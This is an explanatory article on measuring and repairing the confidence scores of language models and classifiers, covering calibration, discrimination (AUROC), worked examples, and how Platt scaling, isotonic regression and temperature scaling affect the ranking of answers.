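# Calibration and discrimination in repairing a preference-tuned model's confidence

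## Two ways a confidence score can be good

A large language model is a program that continues text, so when given a question it usually produces an answer. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. A confidence score is a number, normally between 0 and 1, that accompanies an answer and should express how likely that answer is to be right. People use these scores to decide which answers to check, and software uses them to decide when to act, stop, or hand a question to a person.

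A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the model's answers are right. If only seven in ten of the answers scored at 90% are correct, for example, calibration is poor. Discrimination is how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It is poor when incorrect answers score as high as correct ones, because no cut-off can then tell them apart. Models tend to be overconfident after preference tuning, the stage of training in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people like better. The simplest remedy is to rescale the scores after training, which improves calibration but hardly changes discrimination.

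Developers rarely publish calibration results for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The older GPT-4 report did include some.

### Where the number comes from

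The most direct source is the arithmetic that produces the text. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a raw number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

In a multiple-choice test, the probability a model gives to the letter of its chosen option can serve as its confidence score. Grimbly (2026) uses this method in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, a study of models in English and 16 African languages. Grimbly asks every question once for each rotation of the options, so that any bias towards a particular position averages out.

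The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is about 0.71 here. Both scores apply to one wording, but the same answer can be worded in several ways. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that "Washington" competes for probability with longer ways of naming the same president. A model can therefore give each phrasing of a correct answer a low probability.

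A confidence score also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four question sets and computed the token probability of each answer twice, once after the bare question and once after the longer prompt that had originally produced it. The same answers averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the longer prompt. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set when scored after the bare question, but overconfident in all 20 when scored after the longer prompt. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete without the score and prompt used to measure it.

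A different approach is to ask the model to grade its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues prompted the model with a question and a proposed answer, followed by the options "True" and "False", and used the probability it assigned to "True" as the score, which they call P(True). Other versions of the prompt offer "Yes" and "No". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers and poorly calibrated.

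One can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. This stated, or verbalised, confidence requires no access to the model's internals, which many commercial providers keep hidden. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompted ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2 for a guess and the probability that it was correct. In another version, the models chose from phrases such as "almost certain", and the researchers converted each phrase to a number using a survey of 123 people.

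Finally, one can ask the model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, define this score, called self-consistency, as the share of the K sampled answers that match the most common one. If seven out of ten samples give the same answer, the score is 0.7. With ten samples, the score moves only in steps of a tenth, so many answers get the same score. Free-form answers also need to be grouped by meaning before counting. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, use a second language model to test whether two answers imply each other, so that "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" count as one answer.

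### Calibration

A score is calibrated if, among all answers with confidence p, a fraction p are right. In symbols:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. A stricter definition of calibration, for questions with several options, requires the probability of every option to match its frequency. The definition here covers only the answer the model gives.

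The idea of calibration is older than machine learning and comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after eight of the fifteen forecasts that gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were a little too low. A single forecast could not have shown this, because calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts.

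A reliability diagram graphs such a table. It groups answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. For n answers in M bins,

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy of bin m − average confidence in bin m|

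where n_m is the number of answers in bin m. Zero is perfect. The value depends somewhat on how one draws the bins: Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each. Wide bins can also conceal errors, because answers that are too confident and answers that are not confident enough cancel out when they share a bin.

### Discrimination

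Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers it uses to do so. The usual measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve comes from sliding a threshold down through the scores and plotting the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area underneath has a simpler reading. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

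AUROC = P(s_right > s_wrong) + ½ P(s_right = s_wrong)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. AUROC does not depend on how many answers are right, so deleting half of the right answers at random would lower a model's accuracy but leave its AUROC the same on average. Grimbly uses this fact as a control.

Good discrimination lets a user set aside the questions the model is likely to get wrong. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate on those questions. The accuracy–coverage curve shows the same trade-off by plotting accuracy on the answered questions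 against coverage, with the least confident answers dropped first. If confidence ranks the answers well, accuracy rises as coverage falls. Papers differ in their labels, and the "AUC" that Tian and colleagues report is the area under this curve, not AUROC. The two are not comparable because the area under the accuracy–coverage curve also rises when the model simply gets more questions right.

### Ten answers under three scores

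Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table gives the ten answers three different confidence scores. The ECE calculation uses ten equal-width bins.

| Answer | Correct? | Constant score | Near-certain score | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 3 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 4 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
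| 5 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0.386 | 0.18 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 |

The constant score puts every answer in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is zero and it is perfectly calibrated. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. All 24 pairs are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score is useless for choosing which answers to check.

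The near-certain score also falls into a single bin, from 0.9 to 1. Its average is 0.986 and the accuracy is 0.6, a gap of 0.386. A user who read the scores as probabilities would expect almost no mistakes among the ten answers, but four are wrong. Yet every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, so AUROC is 1, and a threshold between 0.98 and 0.99 would keep exactly the six right answers.

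Scores from real models look more like the mixed one. Four answers have confidence 0.9 and three of them are right, a gap of 0.15. Three have confidence 0.8 and two are right, a gap of 0.13. Three have confidence 0.6 and one is right, a gap of 0.27. Weighting the gaps by the size of each group gives

ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.3 × 0.267 = 0.18

For AUROC, each right answer at 0.9 ranks above three of the wrong answers and ties with one, for 3.5 points. Each right answer at 0.8 gets 2.5 points, and the right answer at 0.6 gets 1 point from two ties. The total is 16.5 out of 24, or 0.69. Abstaining on less confident answers raises accuracy slightly, from 60% on all ten answers to 71% on the seven with confidence of at least 0.8 and 75% on the four at 0.9.

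A confidence score can have perfect calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse. Both can be perfect only if the score is 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. If AUROC is 1, no right answer shares a score with a wrong one, so the answers at any given score are all right or all wrong, and calibration requires that score to be 1 or 0.

In experiments, changing the prompt can also affect calibration and discrimination by different amounts. In Kim and Kang's experiment, moving from the bare question to the original prompt raised the token score's average AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757, while its average ECE barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308. Kadavath and colleagues saw roughly the reverse with P(True), where adding worked examples to the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC.

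Some researchers prefer a single figure that reflects both calibration and discrimination. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. On the ten answers it is 0.240 for the constant score, 0.384 for the near-certain score and 0.244 for the mixed score. The constant score does slightly better than the mixed score, even though it cannot pick out any mistakes and the mixed score can. A Brier score alone does not distinguish poor calibration from poor discrimination, which is a serious drawback when deciding what to repair.

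### Training, tuning and recalibration

Developers build a chat model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the main part of pretraining. They released their data and the intermediate versions of their models, so outsiders can compare a model before and after each step. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text without any particular tendency to answer and stop. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a Llama base model that completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the correct name, then continues with senators, executive orders and facts about the calendar.

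Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the format of a helpful reply by imitating well-written responses to prompts.

Preference tuning uses judgements of which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

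Reinforcement learning on checkable answers takes its reward from an automatic test, such as whether the final number in a calculation is correct or whether a program runs correctly. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as a baseline. Training then makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. If three of eight answers are right and earn one point each, the baseline is 0.375. The reward here depends on correctness, whereas in preference tuning it depends on what a judge prefers, and a judge may prefer a confident error. Many recent models go through both kinds of training. The reasoning version of Olmo 3, for example, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable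 answers.

Post-hoc recalibration happens after training and doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An engineer collects questions with known answers that weren't used in training, records the model's scores on them, and fits a function that turns each old score into a new one. The best-known method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one fitted number T before the softmax. If two options have logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. A larger T brings the probabilities closer to equal. Platt scaling instead multiplies the score by a fitted slope, adds a fitted shift, and passes the result through an S-shaped curve.

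In the ten-answer example, a function that maps 0.99 to 1 and 0.98 to 0 would completely fix the near-certain score. No function can make the constant score distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because every answer has the same score of 0.6 and would be mapped to the same number. A model fresh from preference tuning could have either fault or some of each, and the repair it needs depends on which.

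## What order-preserving recalibration leaves unchanged

Most post-hoc recalibration replaces a confidence score s with g(s), where g is a fitted function. Usually g is order-preserving, meaning it never ranks a lower score above a higher one. If it also never maps two different scores to the same value, it is strictly increasing. A strictly increasing function leaves discrimination unchanged, though it can change calibration a great deal.

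### The theorem and its proof

Take any two answers i and j. If g is strictly increasing, then

s_i > s_j exactly when g(s_i) > g(s_j), and s_i = s_j exactly when g(s_i) = g(s_j)

AUROC depends only on comparisons of this kind between right and wrong answers, so it stays the same to the last decimal.

The accuracy–coverage curve is the same under the old and new scores. A threshold on either score keeps the answers at the top of the ranking, down to some point. Since the ranking is the same under both scores, for any threshold on one score, some threshold on the other keeps the same answers. Those two thresholds give the same coverage and accuracy, which depend only on which answers the system keeps.

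*A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) lists the ROC half of this result among the basic properties of ROC curves, valid for any scoring function and any pair of distributions. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves the accuracy–coverage half for the confidence that language models state in their answers. Neither proof requires g to be a good fit, so an engineer who fits g on too few answers may ruin the calibration but will not change the ranking.

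Platt scaling is the standard case. Applied to the log-odds of a confidence score, it has the form

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b)))

with a fitted slope a and shift b. It is strictly increasing whenever a is positive. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, for example, confidences of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.86, 0.65 and 0.55. All three are lower, but they are in the same order.

Shen's experiment shows that a model can be well calibrated after recalibration and still discriminate poorly. Eleven open models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence as a whole number out of 100. Shen fitted Platt scaling on 200 questions from each of two question sets and tested it on the rest. The slope was positive for all 22 combinations of model and question set, so the scaling preserved the order of the confidence scores. On school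 science questions, it cut the ECE of the smallest Gemma 3 model from 0.687 to 0.030 but left its AUROC at 0.516, which is close to chance. Greater accuracy did not guarantee better discrimination, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got 89.2% of the same questions right with an AUROC of 0.509.

*Pinocchio* (2026), which presents a fast method for estimating a black-box language model's uncertainty, reports a similar result. Platt scaling with about 100 labelled examples cut the method's ECE from 0.271 to 0.050 and left its AUROC unchanged. The method's AUROC fell on a subject area missing from its training data, and recalibration repaired the calibration but not the AUROC.

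Recalibration does change what a threshold means. Suppose a system answers only when its confidence is at least 0.9. Of the three answers above, it would give two before Platt scaling and none afterwards. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 brings the same two back. Recalibration therefore moves a system with a fixed threshold to a different point on the same accuracy–coverage curve. If the new scores are calibrated, they can be read as probabilities, so answers above a threshold of 0.9 are right at least nine times in ten.

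### Isotonic regression and ties

Isotonic regression is order-preserving but not strictly increasing, so the theorem does not cover it. The method sorts the labelled answers from lowest to highest confidence and looks for new scores r that solve

minimise Σ_i (y_i − r_i)², subject to r_1 ≤ r_2 ≤ … ≤ r_n

where y_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The constraint allows neighbouring answers to have equal scores. A simple procedure called pool adjacent violators finds the solution. It starts by giving every answer its own y as a score. Wherever an answer has a lower value than the one ranked just below it, the procedure merges the two and gives both their average, and it continues until no such reversals remain.

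Six answers are enough to see the effect:

| Answer | Old confidence | Correct? | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | wrong | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | right | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | right | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0.4 | wrong | 0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | wrong | 0 |

Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives nine pairs. Under the old score, answer 1 ranks above all three wrong answers, while answers 3 and 4 rank above answers 5 and 6 but below answer 2, so AUROC is 7/9. Pool adjacent violators first merges answers 2 and 3 at a value of 1/2. This is lower than answer 4's value of 1, so all three merge at 2/3. Answer 2 is now tied with answers 3 and 4, and each tie counts for half a point, so AUROC rises to 8/9.

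The ROC curve shows this gain. As we go down the old ranking, each right answer moves the curve up by a third and each wrong answer moves it right by a third. The curve climbs from (0, 0) to (0, 1/3), runs right to a notch at (1/3, 1/3), climbs to (1/3, 1) and ends at (1, 1). Pooling ties answers 2, 3 and 4, so the new curve runs straight from (0, 1/3) to (1/3, 1), which adds a triangle of area 1/9. The new curve is the convex hull of the old one, meaning the lowest curve without notches that lies on or above the old curve.

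Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull*, showed that pool adjacent violators is in general equivalent to taking the convex hull of the ROC curve. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, prove this by plotting the running total of right answers against the number of answers counted so far. Isotonic regression finds the convex hull of that graph, and a change of axes turns the graph into the ROC curve. So on the data used for fitting, isotonic regression can raise AUROC but never lower it.

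The ties limit how many answers a system can keep. Before pooling, it could keep any number of the six. Now its thresholds can keep only one, four or six, and to keep three it must choose two of the tied answers at random. Gneiting and Vogel (2018) explain in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* that the straight segments of an ROC curve represent random choices of this kind. In Shen's experiment, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one, so Shen used Platt scaling for the abstention tests.

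Isotonic regression also gives scores of exactly 1 or 0 to groups at either end whose answers happen to be all correct or all incorrect, such as answers 1, 5 and 6. *Beyond ECE* (2026) examines the consequences for XGBoost, a tree-based classifier, on 15 datasets, using a measure that penalises wrong predictions made with near certainty. Six datasets counted as risky by this measure before recalibration, eleven after isotonic regression and three after Platt scaling. Silva Filho and colleagues describe a common precaution, which is to move the extreme scores slightly away from 0 and 1.

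### Why the gain may not last

The rise from 7/9 to 8/9 is measured on the same six answers that determined the pools, so it may not hold for new answers. If the old confidences were perfectly calibrated and future answers were spread evenly over the six scores, the old score's AUROC on those answers would be 0.778, which happens to equal 7/9 again. The fitted map would lower it to 0.743, because it ties 0.8 with 0.6, and 0.4 with 0.2, although these scores reflect real differences in the chance of being right. Under this assumption, answer 2 was just unlucky, and isotonic regression changed the map as if the ranking had been wrong.

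If the chance of being right rises with the score over its whole range, pooling can only lower AUROC on new data, on average. The loss shrinks as the sample grows. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) shows that the ROC curve of the isotonic fit converges to the convex hull of the true curve as data accumulate, and in this case the hull is the true curve itself. A lasting gain therefore requires a range where higher confidence really does go with a lower chance of being right. Lim and Won (2012), in *ROC Convex Hull and Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, treat the hull as a statistical estimate and provide a resampling method for judging its uncertainty. A gain measured on the fitting data is likewise an uncertain estimate.

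Published versions of the theorem differ in how carefully they treat ties. Gneiting and Vogel state it only for strictly increasing functions, as do Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, who treat the effect of pooling separately. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, allow any order-preserving function and say that the ROC curve is unchanged "up to tie-handling conventions". Their argument shows that every threshold on the new score matches one on the old score, which is half of the theorem, but some old thresholds may have no match.

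Manokhin (2026), in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, states without the qualification that any order-preserving function leaves AUROC unchanged. The six answers are a counterexample. The constant function is a more extreme one, since it never reverses an order but always gives an AUROC of 0.5. The proof omits the case where two different scores become equal. In Manokhin's own measurements, AUROC fell slightly, by 0.6 to 0.7% on average for three classifiers, after Venn–Abers calibration, a method built on isotonic regression.

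Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make inconsistent claims about whether recalibration changes which answers are accepted. They first say that isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, leave the set of accepted answers identical. They then warn that binning destroys the order within each bin, so selection among the tied answers is effectively random. The warning is correct, and histogram binning can even reverse the order of answers in different bins, because a bin with higher scores can have lower accuracy.

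### When higher confidence does not mean a better chance

The theorem says that a strictly increasing map keeps the ranking a score already provides. Some other function of the same score may provide a better one. Define

q(s) = P(answer is right | confidence = s)

No function of the score can rank answers better than q does. Suppose a system keeps some answers with confidence u and drops some with confidence v, although q(v) is higher than q(u). Swapping equal numbers of the two would raise expected accuracy without changing coverage, so the best policy at any coverage is to keep the answers with the highest q. The same ordering gives the highest possible AUROC. q is also perfectly calibrated, because it assigns each answer the accuracy found at its score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that q is the best possible recalibration under the Brier score and similar measures.

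If q rises with the score, the original ranking is already the best one. Gneiting and Vogel prove that q rises with the score exactly when the ROC curve is concave, with no notches. Medlock and Oppenheim (2020), in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests*, reach the same condition from signal detection theory, showing that accepting everything above a threshold is optimal only if the curve is concave. They also give a procedure for building the optimal curve from a notched one.

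An example adapted from Dey and colleagues shows how far an order-preserving map can fall short of the best ranking. A model uses three confidence scores equally often. Answers scored 0 are always wrong, answers scored 0.5 are always right, and answers scored 1 are right half the time. The raw score has an AUROC of 13/18, or 0.72. Given plenty of data, isotonic regression merges the upper two scores at 0.75 and raises AUROC to 15/18, or 0.83. This gain carries over to new answers because answers scored 1 really are less accurate than those scored 0.5. The best ranking puts the answers scored 0.5 on top, for an AUROC of 17/18, or 0.94. That ranking uses only information in the original score. Isotonic regression cannot produce it because it can merge scores but not reorder them.

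In the extreme case, the score tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Replacing s with 1 − s reverses every comparison and leaves ties alone, so an AUROC of A becomes 1 − A. A score with an AUROC of 0.35 is therefore as useful as one with 0.65, once someone knows to reverse it. Isotonic regression cannot reverse the score. If the chance of being right falls steadily as the score rises, it gives every answer the same value, and AUROC becomes 0.5. Platt scaling can reverse the score if the software allows a negative slope, which makes g a decreasing function.

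Reversing a score helps only if the inversion is stable. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.4 because the model is most confident on one kind of trick question. If those questions later become rare and the original score's AUROC rises to 0.6, the reversed score will have an AUROC of 0.4. The evidence for an inversion can also be weak. Five of Shen's 22 combinations had an AUROC below 0.5 on the test questions, the lowest being 0.468, but all five had positive slopes when fitted on the calibration questions. In samples of this size, the AUROC of an uninformative score would have a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so chance could explain all five results, and reversing those scores would have been a gamble at best.

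Sampling error also explains why engineers usually use only order-preserving maps, even though q may have dips. They have to estimate q from a limited number of labelled answers, and a method that can fit any shape will fit noise in the data. Requiring the map to preserve order rules out many of these false improvements, along with some real ones. Berta and colleagues compared isotonic regression with an unrestricted binning method on Covertype, a dataset of forest types. As the unrestricted bins became finer, the fit kept improving on the calibration data but got worse on the test data. Isotonic regression stopped adding bins at about the point where its test error was lowest.

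### Scores that have become equal

As with the constant score in the ten-answer example, no function of the score can separate answers that share a score. Ties therefore limit AUROC. Suppose 80% of a model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones have a stated confidence of exactly 95%. Then 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the right–wrong pairs are tied. Each tied pair counts as half a correctly ordered pair, so no function of the score can have an AUROC above 1 − 0.48/2 = 0.76, even if it orders all the other pairs correctly.

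Stated confidence is prone to this problem because models use few distinct numbers, and most of those are high. In Shen's experiment, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every combination of model and question set. Token probabilities have more digits, but rounding can remove them. If a log file stores three decimals, 0.99961 and 0.99998 both become 1.000. In 32-bit arithmetic, when there are only two options, the leading option's probability comes out as exactly 1 whether the logits differ by 20 or by 30.

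Scores crowded together near 1 can still be separated if enough digits are kept. A strictly increasing map can spread 0.99961 and 0.99998 as far apart as the data justify while preserving their order. Saving the logits before any rounding is useful because they can still distinguish answers whose probabilities have become equal. Temperature scaling uses the logits of all the options. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) points out that its effect therefore depends on the whole set of probabilities, not only on the confidence score.

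The claim that "recalibration cannot improve discrimination" is therefore too broad. Isotonic regression can improve it, and so can a reversal. The precise claim is that no function of a score can add information about correctness that the score lacks. In symbols, for any function g,

P(answer is right | s, g(s)) = P(answer is right | s)

Someone who knows s learns nothing more from g(s). A function of s can improve the ordering, as q does, or lose some of the information by creating ties.

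The claim is about answers in general, and a small test set can make it look false. If 1,000 answers all have different scores, each score identifies its question, so a function can memorise which scores belonged to right answers and reach an AUROC of 1 on those 1,000. This function is useless on new questions. Dey and colleagues make the related point that a score may in principle retain all the relevant information while the function needed to extract it remains very hard to learn.

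They also describe a model whose confidence scores can't be used to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. All its mistakes are on questions where it confuses minutes with hours, so anyone who read the questions could predict them. A method would need a second input, such as the text of the question, to separate out the mistakes.

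## Recalibration methods that do change the order of answers

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number. This preserves the order of the options within a single question, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change, and people often call the method order-preserving. However, AUROC and the accuracy–coverage curve depend on how answers to different questions rank by confidence, and temperature scaling can change that ranking.

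### How two questions can swap places

Take two questions with four options each:

| Question | Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, −10, −10 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| B | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

In question A, the leading option has one rival, one unit behind. In question B, it has three rivals, each two units behind. Confidence is higher on A at T = 1 and on B at T = 0.5.

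Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the leading option's term shows why:

top probability = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−d_j / T))

Here d_j is the leader's logit minus rival j's. At T = 1 the sum is 0.37 for A, nearly all of it from the close rival, and 0.41 for B. At T = 0.5 the sums are 0.14 for A and 0.05 for B. The order of the two questions reverses at T = 0.91, where one rival at distance 1 adds as much to the sum as three at distance 2.

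*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising the temperature T never raises the top probability of any question. The scores therefore all move in the same direction, but by different amounts. As T approaches 0, only the closest competing answer matters, and the ranking becomes a ranking by margin, the gap between the two highest logits. At very high temperatures, all the competing answers count about equally, and the ranking approaches one by the gap between the highest logit and the average logit.

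With two options, there is only one distance d, and the top probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)). This probability rises with d at every temperature, so changing the temperature never changes the order of the questions. The strict theorem therefore applies to temperature scaling of a score based on two options, such as "True" and "False".

With three or more options, the theorem doesn't apply because the new score is no longer a function of the old one. If B's leading logit is 2.1 instead of 2, both questions have a top probability of 0.73 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, A's rises to 0.88 and B's to 0.96. A function of the top probability alone would give both questions the same new score, but temperature scaling uses all the logits, which also determine how the remaining probability is divided among the other options.

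The number of options limits how much this matters. Suppose two questions with K options have the same top probability s at T = 1. At another temperature, their odds, s / (1 − s), can differ by a factor of at most

(K − 1)^|1/T − 1|

The extreme cases are a question where one rival holds all the remaining probability and a question where all K − 1 rivals share it equally. With two options the factor is 1, so the order of answers can't change. At T = 1.5 the factor is 1.4 for four options and 10 for a thousand. At that temperature, a confidence of 0.8 falls to 0.72 if one rival holds the other 0.2, to 0.64 if three rivals share it equally, and to 0.20 if 999 do.

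### Broken confidence in image classifiers

The largest test of these effects comes from image recognition. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, compared more than 20 post-hoc methods on 84 classifiers that sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They tuned each method on 5,000 images and tested it on another 45,000, and repeated this with ten random splits.

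Some accurate classifiers had confidence scores that were surprisingly bad at separating correct answers from wrong ones. EfficientNet-V2-XL classified 86% of images correctly, but no threshold on its top probability could bring the error rate on the images it answered below 5%. After the best repair, it could reach a 2% error rate while answering for 55% of images.

That repair was logit normalisation. It subtracts the average logit z̄ from every logit, divides by a measure of their overall size, and uses the largest result as the score:

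score = max_k (z_k − z̄) / (Σ_j |z_j − z̄|^p)^(1/p)

The only parameter to fit is p, and its best value was usually 5 or 6. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose it. The score lies between 0 and 1 but is not a probability.

The table compares AUROC for EfficientNet-V2-XL and for VGG16, an older and less accurate classifier.

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
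| Top probability at T = 1 | 0.773 | 0.866 |
| Top probability, T fitted to the log loss | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Top probability, T fitted to selective prediction | 0.861 | 0.866 |
| Margin between the top two logits | 0.860 | 0.848 |
| Logit normalisation | 0.874 | 0.855 |

T is usually fitted by minimizing the log loss, which is the average of −log(probability of the correct option). Each question contributes to this average separately, so any improvement in the ranking is a side effect. Cattelan and Silva note that Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, in an earlier evaluation, found that temperatures fitted this way improved the ranking for some classifiers and worsened it for others.

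Of the 84 classifiers, 58 gained noticeably from at least one of the methods. For the other 26, including VGG16, none of the methods beat the plain top probability. After the methods were applied, classifiers with similar accuracy were about equally good at selective prediction. The gains also held on new data. On a newly collected set of ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy dropped from 81% to 70%. It could get back to 81% by answering only for the images it was most confident about, which were 76% of the set using the top probability and 79% using logit normalisation.

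The broken classifiers were mostly underconfident, giving too much probability to implausible options. In EfficientNet-B3, for example, the options ranked 100th and below together had twice the weight of the runner-up in the softmax sum. A low temperature or logit normalisation reduced this to less than a fortieth. Cattelan and Silva had expected overconfidence to spoil the ranking, but their results ruled that out. They suspect the cause is training techniques that soften the correct labels, such as label smoothing, but did not test this.

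Calibrating an overconfident model requires a temperature above 1, which gives distant options more weight. If those options carry mostly noise, improving calibration this way will make the ranking worse.

Even in the image tests, the best temperature for calibration was not the best for ranking. Fitting T to the log loss cut the average ECE from 0.131 to 0.030, while fitting it to selective prediction left the ECE at 0.104 but improved the ranking more. An engineer can get both benefits by first choosing the score that ranks answers best and then calibrating it with a strictly increasing map, which by the strict theorem leaves the ranking unchanged.

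### Binning, vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling

Histogram binning changes the order without using any new information. Suppose an engineer has 50 labelled answers with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, of which 42 are right, and 50 between 0.8 and 0.9, of which 40 are right. Binning scores the first group 0.84 and the second 0.80, so every answer in the lower bin ranks above every answer in the higher one. With 50 answers, a bin's accuracy has a standard error of more than 0.05, so chance could easily cause this reversal.

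Vector scaling works on the logits and gives each option k its own multiplier and shift:

new z_k = w_k × z_k + b_k

Matrix scaling lets each new logit depend on all the old ones. Dirichlet scaling applies the same kind of formula to the logarithms of the probabilities.

These methods can change how answers rank by confidence even when each question has only two options. Suppose a model chooses the first option on one question, with a logit lead of 1.0, and the second option on another, with a lead of 1.2. Its confidences are 0.73 and 0.77. If vector scaling raises the first option's logit by 0.5 on both questions, the leads become 1.5 and 0.7, and the confidences become 0.82 and 0.67. The model still chooses the same answers, but it is now more confident in its answer to the first question.

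A larger shift would change the answers. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method of this linear kind that never changes them. Part of their argument is that if two options receive different shifts, a question on which they were nearly tied will change its answer. If the options receive different multipliers, the same happens when both logits are large and nearly equal. The theorem covers only whether the top option stays the same within each question, not the order of different questions.

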